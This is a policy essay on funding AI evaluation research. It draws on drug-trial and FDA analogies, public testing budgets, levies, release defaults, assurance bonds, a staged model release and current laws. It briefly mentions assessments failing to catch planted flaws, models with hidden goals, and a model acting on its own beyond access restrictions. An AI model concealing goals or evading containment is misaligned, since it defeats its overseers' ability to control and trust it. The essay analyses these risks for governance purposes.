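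Some tests need knowledge that companies cannot easily get. An evaluator might need classified records of past weapons programmes to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main AI testing centre. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that allow testing in classified settings. Developers often provide the centre with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none.

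*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. For example, a test can measure how well a model solves ordinary laboratory problems.

A regulator also needs staff who know how tests go wrong, and people learn this mostly by building and running them. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that if an agency instead relies on measures that developers helped to write, it gives official authority to the industry's preferences. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the US government to rebuild its own expertise.

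### A trial that drug companies had little reason to run

By the early 1990s, doctors could treat high blood pressure with diuretics, which dated from the 1950s and cost pennies a day, or with newer drugs that cost many times more. All of these drugs lowered blood pressure, but nobody knew whether the newer ones prevented more heart attacks. The makers of the newer drugs could lose sales if they ran a trial to find out, and the makers of generic diuretics earned too little to pay for one.

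The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, organised the comparison in a trial called ALLHAT. From 1994, the trial enrolled 42,418 people aged 55 or over at 623 clinics and randomly assigned each person to the diuretic chlorthalidone or one of three newer drugs. It cost about $130 million. Pfizer, which made two of the newer drugs, contributed money and pills, so taxpayers did not pay for everything.

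ALLHAT cost about $3,100 per patient, less than a tenth of the median for the drug trials that Moore and colleagues later studied. Prices rose in between, but ALLHAT also cost less because it used ordinary clinics and simple procedures.

In 2000 the organisers stopped giving one of Pfizer's drugs, doxazosin, because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic. The results for the other drugs came out in December 2002:

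| Drug | Heart attack or death from coronary disease within six years | Heart failure within six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorthalidone (diuretic) | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Amlodipine | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Lisinopril | 11.4% | 8.7% |

The cheapest drug prevented heart attacks as well as the others did and prevented more heart failure. Fischer and Avorn estimated in 2004 that prescribing according to the evidence could save about $1.2 billion a year on treating older Americans alone. At that rate, the savings would have covered the trial's cost in about six weeks.

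Most of those savings never came. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that the share of patients with high blood pressure who took a diuretic had risen only from 30–35% to about 40%. Companies kept promoting the newer drugs, and some doctors worried that diuretics raised blood sugar. By 2002 an even newer class of drugs, which the trial had not included, was also available. The institute could publish its findings and send experts to explain them, but it had no power over what doctors prescribed.

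An AI regulator could do more with such a result if the law let it require a better test before release. But an eight-year study would have to examine something that stays relevant after particular models are replaced, such as how often a type of alignment assessment fails to detect a dangerous model. Every developer that relies on that type of assessment has a reason not to investigate this.

### Why taxpayers might object

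If taxpayers funded the $20 million study, the five developers would save $30 million between them. That looks like a poor use of public money when the developers are among the richest companies in the world. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AI companies should bear most of the cost of evaluation because they gain the most from advanced models.

The objection is strongest when developers would have done the research themselves, because the public then gets nothing extra except perhaps open results. It is weaker when the research would also protect people who never used the models. If the same study also prevented $50 million of expected harm to those people, taxpayers as a group would gain even though the developers gained too, but taxpayers would gain more if the developers paid.

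Political priorities can also change faster than a study can finish. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, according to MeriTalk. Congress instead raised it by $392 million, to $1.85 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ. Congress also set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

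Next year's budget is still unsettled. McKenzie (2026) reports in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* that House Republicans have proposed cuts to several science agencies, though smaller ones than the White House wants. The current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A laboratory starting a two-year validation study in January would have to hire people without knowing whether it could keep them.

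CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

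CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. Open results are one of the main reasons to use public money, and a secret government evaluation helps other researchers no more than a secret corporate one. Some findings are too dangerous to release, but the centre could still publish its general methods and the questions it failed to answer.

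Pay is the other difficulty, because most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that. Khan notes that special hiring powers would let CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap. The people it most needs have often worked for the developers it tests, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

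Britain's AISI shows that a government can compete for some of these people. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung from OpenAI as its chief technology officer. Early access to every major developer's models attracts researchers, but that attraction would fade if the developers withdrew their cooperation, which is still voluntary in Britain.

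### The regulator's laboratory or a research grant?

Public money can fund research inside a regulator or testing institute, or grants to outside scientists. A regulator's staff can see confidential models and choose questions that matter for decisions they must make soon. Outside scientists have more freedom to try odd ideas and to publish results that make the regulator look bad.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest first asking who could develop a particular evaluation, and then which of those candidates should. The first answer depends on skills, money, security clearance and access to the model. The second depends on who would be fastest, who has a conflict of interest, and whether a public body could tell if the evaluation didn't work.

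They apply this to biological weapons. In one possible evaluation, testers look for detailed instructions for advanced weapons and examine the model's inner workings. Because this may need classified information and extensive access, they would have a public institute develop it in-house. Another evaluation is an uplift study based on public information. For that, they would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and possibly also require companies to develop some evaluations whose quality others can check.

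The assumption that an uplift study is fairly cheap to develop may hold for the design, but it leaves out the cost of validating the harmless stand-in tasks.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, reached a similar division by comparing nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive or the industry had only a few large companies. In aviation, for example, public bodies help write the tests, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

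On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in the most safety-critical model evaluations, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle more routine work, such as checking a company's governance or running standard benchmarks, under public supervision. The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but does not measure whether the division made anyone safer. It also covers who should do the testing, not who should pay for it. For funding, Stein and colleagues favour a mixture of public budgets and industry fees.

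For open questions in AI, the division might look like this:

| Open question | Suitable use of public money | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model help with weapons work beyond what is already public? | A regulator's or institute's own research | The work may need classified information and a model without safeguards |
| How large must an uplift trial be before a regulator trusts it? | The regulator's own research | The regulator has to decide how much error it will accept |
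| How often do alignment assessments miss a planted flaw? | An outside study that the regulator commissions | The evaluators must not know which models have flaws |
| Do harmless laboratory tasks predict dangerous skill? | Grants to several teams, with help from the regulator on access | Independent replication matters, and the answer would apply to many models |
| Does a model's written reasoning reflect what drives its answers? | Science grants | Researchers can start with openly available models and may need to try many approaches |

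Science agencies usually choose projects through peer review, which is good for basic research but slow. If a team waits six months for a decision and then works for three years, the length of task that models can complete would double more than eleven times before the project ended, on METR's trend. Grants therefore suit questions about how tests work in general better than questions about any particular model.

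Academic reviewers also tend to prefer new ideas to careful replication, so an agency that wants to know whether a test is reliable would have to set money aside to repeat old experiments. Khan makes the related point that a testing centre's grants influence which methods and evaluators survive. If CAISI funded only groups whose methods developers liked, it could reproduce the industry's preferences with public money.

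The two routes can overlap. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has expertise that CAISI would struggle to hire, but it also sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. CAISI should therefore have someone without those ties check the benchmark.

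NIST has also started a platform that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A public body is well placed to keep such data away from developers.

### What governments spend now

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Even if it had spent $10 million a year for two years on nothing else, the average evaluation would have cost less than $500,000. Paying the novices in one full uplift trial could cost more than that, so most of the 40 were presumably cheaper tests.

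| Body | Public money | Staff | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | – | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Tests of more than 30 models by December 2025, plus research grants |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for outside technical help with AI safety, over several years | More than 125, most of whom do other work | Tenders for evaluations in five areas of risk and for software to test AI agents |

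AISI does its own research and also funds outsiders. It began its Systemic AI Safety Grants with £4 million for 20 projects on how AI affects society. Its larger Alignment Project pays for research on keeping AI systems under control, with individual grants of up to £1 million. The EU AI Office relies more on contractors. In 2025 it invited bids to help it evaluate chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider social harms. A contract gives the office more say over the work than a grant, but its staff still have to be able to judge the contractor's work.

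Developers spend far more than CAISI. Alphabet plans capital spending of up to $23 million an hour in 2026, a rate that would use up CAISI's annual budget in less than half an hour. Most of that money goes on data centres and equipment, so the comparison shows what companies could afford, not what they spend on safety. Comparing testing budgets would be fairer, but developers do not generally publish them.

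No one knows how large a public testing body needs to be. Stein and colleagues took the number of public auditors in other industries and scaled it to a US AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. This gave fewer than 30 staff based on accounting, 100–200 based on medical devices, 600–900 based on aviation and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that AI might need hundreds, and called the estimate a rough first approximation. The number of audits may depend more on the number of models than on revenue.

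Counting tasks is probably a better guide. Stein and colleagues think that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people, so four threats could take up to 48. At $250,000 per person a year, including overheads, they would cost up to $12 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. Khan adds that computing for the tests is fairly cheap, but classified computing facilities are not. Congress has discussed giving the centre $20 million or even $100 million a year, though the congressman who proposed the larger figure said the right amount could not yet be known, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

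### Public research at the developers' expense

A levy on developers would pay for the research and let a public body choose it. This would address the complaint that public funding subsidises rich companies, although developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers.

Since the early 2000s, Italy has required pharmaceutical companies to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs into a fund at the national medicines agency. Part of the money goes to independent research on subjects that companies neglect, such as rare diseases and comparisons between existing drugs. From 2005 to 2007, the agency committed about €78 million to 151 studies. Even with the levy, it later let several years pass between some calls for proposals.

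The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but under a 2019 law, taxpayers cover the cost of working out how to regulate advanced reactors. Otherwise the owners of old plants would be paying to help new competitors enter the market. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers for reviewing their models and use taxes for its most basic research. But the argument for using taxes is weaker in AI, because the companies selling today's models are mostly the same ones building the next.

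A levy can make an agency financially dependent on the industry even if no company threatens it. Suppose a levy on AI revenue raises $100 million a year for a research agency, which then correctly finds that a popular type of model is too dangerous to sell. If withdrawing those models cut the industry's revenue by 40%, the agency would lose $40 million of its funding.

Legislators could weaken that link by fixing the agency's budget for five years and adjusting the levy rate to raise that amount. If the levy fell short in a given year, taxpayers would cover the difference. The levy should not be periodically negotiated with developers, as the FDA's user fees are with industry, and the law should let people with no stake in the companies choose the projects. The money would also need protection from politicians. In the 1990s and 2000s, Congress repeatedly diverted fees that the US patent office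 had collected to other purposes.

Voluntary contributions offer less protection. AISI's Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI had given £5.6 million, about a fifth. AISI tests models from some of the same companies. The risk to its testing is probably small, because taxpayers fund its main budget and £5.6 million is less than a tenth of its annual funding. But the people choosing projects know that the grants programme would shrink noticeably if OpenAI declined to give again.

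## Who should bear the cost while a question stays unanswered?

Whether or not anyone pays for research, the rule for release determines who bears the consequences of an open question until it is answered. If a developer releases a model whose dangers nobody can measure, the public bears the risk. If the developer holds the model back, it loses sales, and the people who would have used the model go without it. Research can take months or years to produce an answer, however well funded it is.

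### Three defaults

A regulator could allow every release unless somebody shows the model is dangerous, or hold every model back until somebody shows it is safe. It could also grant conditional release, which lets the developer sell the model on limited terms while completing required studies.

| Default | Who bears the cost for now | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless shown dangerous | The public, as risk | The developer has little reason to seek an answer that might stop its sales |
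| Hold until shown safe | The developer and would-be users, as delay | The developer will pay for an answer if it expects a good one soon |
| Conditional release | Both, depending on the conditions | The developer will finish the study if being late costs it more than finishing |

Holding a model back can give its developer a strong incentive to pay for research. A developer that loses $70 million in profit for every month of delay would gain by spending up to $70 million to get an answer a month sooner. It might even fund the $20 million validation study described earlier by itself and let its rivals use the result. But if no study could settle the question, the rule amounts to a ban.

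### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose a three-month study would reveal whether a model is going to cause $10 billion of harm, in time to prevent it. Delay costs the developer and its customers $100 million a month. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,H > C\,T$$

where $p$ is the chance of the harm, $d$ is the share of it that the study would avert, $H$ is its size, $C$ is the monthly cost of delay and $T$ is the number of months. If the study averts all of the harm, $d$ is 1. At a 5% chance of harm, waiting saves $500 million on average and costs $300 million. At 2% it saves only $200 million, so it does not pay. The break-even point is 3%, or 6% if the study would catch the danger only half the time.

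A developer's lost sales can overstate the cost of delay to society, because some of those sales go to rivals. If $60 million of the $100 million moved to a safer competitor, society would lose only $40 million a month, and waiting would be worthwhile at any chance above 1.2%. But if the competitor's model were just as dangerous, the study might prevent very little harm.

The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. At a 2% chance of harm, immediate release is $100 million better overall, but it saves the developer and its customers $300 million while exposing other people to $200 million of expected harm. The developer could pay those people $200 million for the risk, and it and its customers would still be $100 million better off. Without such a payment, the release can be unfair even if it is efficient.

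Limited release changes the result. Suppose that for three months the developer supplies only a small group of users, who get 40% of the model's benefits and create 5% of the risk. The cost of delay falls to $180 million, and the average total costs are:

| Chance of harm | Full release now | Hold for three months | Limited release for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $300 million | $185 million |
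| 2% | $200 million | $300 million | $190 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $300 million | $205 million |
| 30% | $3 billion | $300 million | $330 million |

With these numbers, limited release is the cheapest option when the chance of harm is between about 2% and 24%. This assumes that the small group of users creates little of the risk. If the group created half of it, perhaps because a thief could copy the model from any one user, limited release would never be the cheapest.

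### The missing probability

Reviewers can often estimate the cost of a month's delay reasonably well, but they may not know the chance of harm. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, explains that an activity without precedent has no past outcomes from which to estimate a probability. The only source of information is research done beforehand.

Asking experts doesn't remove the problem, because the decision can depend on how their estimates are combined. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the $10 billion harm at 0.1% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, which favours waiting over full release. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer when estimates differ by large multiples, is 1%, which favours releasing now. A regulator that trusts the two experts equally and wants to minimise the average loss should use the ordinary average,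 but it may have no good reason to trust them equally.

Some developers argue that they can get the missing information only by releasing the system. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only way to address AI's risks properly was to "ship product and learn". Economic models support this under some conditions. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in which society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes and delay can be wise, with one by Gans (2024), in which society learns by using the technology and faster adoption can be wise if it can be reversed.

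Researchers can, without releasing a model, measure how often an alignment assessment misses a planted flaw, but they will probably learn more after release about how millions of people misuse the model. A developer that says it needs to learn from users should therefore be able to explain what it expects to learn and why a laboratory study could not show it.

### A model of approval, withdrawal and liability

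*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how a regulator should act when evidence arrives both before and after release. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Let $q$ be the current probability that it is good. Before release, testing costs money and moves $q$ up or down. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it is on sale.

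An ideal regulator would set three thresholds:

$$s^* \le z^* \le S^*$$

It abandons the product if testing lowers $q$ to $s^*$ and releases it if $q$ reaches $S^*$. If $q$ later falls to $z^*$, it withdraws the product. For example, if $S^*$ is 90% and the other two thresholds are 50% and 70%, an AI model with an 80% chance of being good would stay in testing if it were unreleased, but stay on sale if it were already out. These outcomes are consistent because extra testing before release can be worth its cost even when the product is already more likely than not to do good overall.

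The firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, because its customers cannot react to the harm. Without regulation, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

Henry and colleagues compare three tools: liability for harm, orders to withdraw, and a combination of prior approval and withdrawal. The firm pays for the testing under all three. The best mix depends on what share of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that share is small, the regulator should use the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal and add some liability. Without the liability, the firm would keep testing poor products for too long in the hope of a lucky result.

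If other people get most of the benefit, the firm stops testing too early because it pays the whole cost. The regulator should then drop liability and demand less evidence than it ideally would. In effect, the public supports some of the research by accepting more risk. A grant towards the cost of testing might encourage the firm to keep testing without lowering the standard, though Henry and colleagues do not include grants among their tools.

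They use aircraft as an example of lenient approval backed by liability. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight, whereas drugs take about twelve years to get from laboratory testing to approval. An official audit in 2015 found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the plane only after the second. So regulators who can withdraw a product may not do so in time, even when the harm is highly visible.

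The basic model also assumes that harm builds up gradually, which leaves time to react. Henry and colleagues note that if the harm comes in a single event, liability no longer prompts the firm to withdraw, so the regulator has to force a withdrawal. If that event were the $10 billion disaster, withdrawing afterward could only prevent a second one.

Withdrawal may be costly too. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) examine when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval of an activity that is expensive to undo and whose harm becomes clear only once it begins. Such a promise could encourage a developer to invest, but it would be hard to defend for an AI model whose dangers were still uncertain.

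### What happened when drug companies promised to finish later

The FDA has used a form of conditional release since 1992, when it responded to the HIV/AIDS crisis by creating accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

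Many companies were slow to finish their confirmatory trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The count of 35 excludes trials that finished late, so it understates how often companies missed their dates.

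Companies could earn a great deal in the meantime. From 2018 to 2021, the government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late cases. A company with a weak drug may earn more if it finishes its trial slowly. Consistent with this, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a cohort study, found that the best cancer drugs finished their trials soonest. Delay can therefore be a warning sign, although trials of weak drugs may also need more time to detect a small effect.

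AACR (2024), a cancer research association, reported that of 46 cancer drugs granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 43% had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years, and the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 41% had not improved survival or quality of life, and 15% had no results yet, according to *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Of the 48 conversions that the study examined, 29 again relied on surrogate measures, so the FDA had often made a provisional approval permanent without learning whether patients lived longer.

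A few very good drugs can outweigh many useless ones, so these figures don't show that accelerated approval was a mistake. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare gained a total of about 76,000 years of life from early access to drugs for 90 newly approved uses. Three of the approvals produced 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit.

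Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Taxpayers bore this cost while the questions were open, even though companies paid for many of the trials. The same money would have paid for about 310 trials measuring outcomes such as death, which Moore and colleagues estimated cost $64.7 million each on average.

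### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the rules in late 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA must now set the conditions of the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date, as the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) explains. The agency can require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

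Starting the trial early makes it easier to finish. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug without enrolling. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it tried to recruit novices for an uplift trial after everybody had access to the model.

Contested withdrawals may also be faster under the new procedure. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, under the old procedure, and seven months to remove the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new one. But companies have contested only three withdrawals, and the other, Avastin for breast cancer, took 11 months under the old procedure.

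Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report that the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Most of the second period came before the reform, so the reform cannot explain much of the change. If the study grouped drugs by when the FDA first approved them, the recent average also leaves out slow trials that have yet to finish.

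Companies can still get accelerated approval under the stricter rules. The FDA granted 12 such approvals in 2025 up to 4 December, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. But the rules can be hard on small companies, because a company that needs approval to raise the money for a trial cannot easily start the trial first. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval.

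An AI regulator could copy the early start, the fixed dates and the regular reports, but it would need much shorter deadlines. In the cohort study, cancer drugs took a median of 3.1 years to reach full approval. An AI developer given that long could sell a model, replace it and retire it before the answer was due. The penalty for a late study should also apply to the developer's next model, so that the developer can't escape its promise by releasing a new version.

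### A deposit against the worst case

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes making a company pay while its risks remain uncertain. The company would deposit a sum equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage its activity might do. It would get the money back, with part of the interest, if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage did occur, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensate the victims.

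This assurance bond puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to do research. Suppose a developer deposits $10 billion that it could have invested at 10% a year, and receives 3% interest. The bond then costs it $700 million a year. If a $20 million study cut the worst-case estimate, and therefore the bond, to $2 billion, the developer would save $560 million a year. It would recover the cost of the study in about two weeks, so it would have good reason to pay for it even if rivals also benefited.

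Setting a bond also requires estimating only how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. That is useful when nobody knows the probability, but it can be very unfair to activities whose worst case is unlikely. A model with a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm would need the same deposit as one with a 0.01% chance, although the expected harm is $500 million for the first and $1 million for the second.

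The proposal works poorly for the largest AI risks. If the worst-case damage were $1 trillion, the deposit would be more than four times what Amazon plans to invest in 2026, and at the same rates it would cost the developer $70 billion a year. For risks this extreme, a full bond would in practice be a ban, while a smaller one would bring back the problem of limited liability. Money also cannot compensate people who have died.

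Refunds would be difficult too, because a developer might never be able to prove that its model has no hidden goals. If the regulator returned the money after a few years without a known incident, it might do so before any harm appeared or anyone traced it to the model. The regulator would also estimate the damage, but unlike an insurer, it would not have to pay if its estimate were wrong.

Bonds have a better record with smaller, well-defined duties, such as restoring land after mining. Boyd (2001) concluded in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* that US assurance rules had significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, although they needed work.

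An AI regulator could use a smaller bond to make sure that a developer finished a promised study. If the developer made $50 million in profit from each month without an answer, it might deposit $600 million and lose $60 million for every month the study was late. The regulator could use the forfeited money to hire another team to do the study. This would address the main weakness of accelerated approval, that companies can profit from delay, though the bond would not cover a disaster. A developer should not lose its deposit for reporting an honest but inconclusive result, since that penalty would encourage it to promise only easy studies.

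### The staged release of Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing is a recent example of limited access. Anthropic gave about 150 organizations the April preview of Claude Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The organizations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

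In the next stage, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. A small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

This arrangement gave other people some of the model's benefits while keeping its most dangerous abilities from most of them. But organizations outside the first group waited about two months for a model of this class, and still did not get its full hacking ability. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards in Fable 5 would sometimes block harmless requests, although they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small hospital that could not use Mythos 5 to check its own software bore more of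 the burden of uncertainty than a large company in the first group.

The early stage may also have reduced the harm. In the earlier calculation, limited release only allowed time for a study. But if the first users repair software that everybody relies on, a later release does less damage even if the model is just as dangerous. A restricted release for biology would be less likely to have this effect, since a few months of early access would not protect people from a new pathogen.

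A clean record among 150 chosen organizations would be weak evidence about the risks of general release. Even if none of them had misused the model, the misuse rate among similar organizations could still be as high as 2%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, 1,000 of 50,000 customers would misuse it. The chosen organizations are also unlikely to include criminals. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 showed that restricting access also does not fully contain a model that acts on its own.

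A regulator could raise the limit on users in steps as evidence came in. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who found that limits that change over time work well when a regulator is unsure how firms learn. If a clean record with 150 users rules out a misuse rate above 2%, a clean record with 1,500 rules out a rate above 0.2%. Before each step, the regulator should decide what evidence would allow the next one and what would send the model back. It would also need the power to recall a model quickly, which is one use for the emergency powers in some current bills.

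### When the honest answer is "insufficient evidence"

An evaluator that can only pass or fail a model has to treat an unanswered question as a pass or a fail. Kalkar and colleagues propose an "insufficient evidence" finding, which avoids this. METR came close to using it in its October review of Anthropic.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" would change little unless the law attached a consequence to it. If models could go on sale unless an evaluator failed them, the finding would work like a pass, and a developer could benefit from supplying as little evidence as possible. If a model needed a pass to go on sale, the same finding would keep it off the market. Under conditional release, it could lead to a limit on users and a deadline for the missing study.

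The reason a question is unanswered should affect who bears the cost. If the developer has withheld its monitoring records, it can end the delay by handing them over, so it is fair to hold the model back at the developer's expense. If nobody has a valid test, the developer can't fix the problem alone, and an indefinite hold would punish it for a gap in science. The regulator could then allow limited use if the possible harm were small or reversible, but if it were catastrophic and permanent, holding the model back might still be right, even though the developer was not at fault.

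Evaluators might report "insufficient evidence" too often, because nobody can easily prove them wrong. They should have to say which evidence is missing and, where they can, what it would cost and how long it would take to get. A regulator could use those figures when deciding whether to wait. If evaluators reported the same gap for five developers, a research fund would also know which test to pay for next.

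## What do current laws and bills say about payment?

The frontier AI laws enacted so far in Europe and the United States leave developers to test their own models at their own expense. Governments pay for most of the official review, though New York can charge developers for it. Research on testing methods gets very little funding. The bill in Congress with the most detailed rules on paying evaluators would give its own regulator almost no money.

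### Laws already enacted

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people attack it. The Act provides no money for this, so the developer pays.

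Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories are expected to give evaluation teams enough staff, computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had ten for Mythos 5.1. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, much like the FDA's rule for devices that resemble older ones. They can also skip it if they search properly and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

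The developer makes that decision about missing evidence, but the European Commission's AI Office can challenge it. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU budget pays for this review. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists also helps develop evaluation tools and benchmarks, but the Act does not set a research budget.

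Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay for their own yearly independent audits and pay the European Commission a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee capped the same way would work badly for AI, because a developer that spent $20 billion and made a loss would owe nothing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require the developer to hire any. State officials receive incident reports and enforce the law without charging developers a fee. The law also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could help university researchers who study evaluation. The CalCompute provision takes effect only if the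 legislature funds it, and the law does not reserve any of the computing for work on test methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can charge fees to large developers. The fees pay for supervision, but the law does not create a fund for new tests.

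AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with Illinois's SB 315, since all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The developer will probably hire and pay the auditor, which would make this another issuer-pays arrangement. If METR's trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks about twelve times as long by the start of 2028.

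Connecticut is piloting independent verification. Publishing the cost of each verification would be useful because the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts. Accounts conflict on whether SB 813, a California bill on independent verification, failed or became law in September 2026.

### An auditor the developer hires

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, which has not passed, addresses how developers may pay the people who judge them.

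The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has two levels of outside checking. The first applies to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over three years. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

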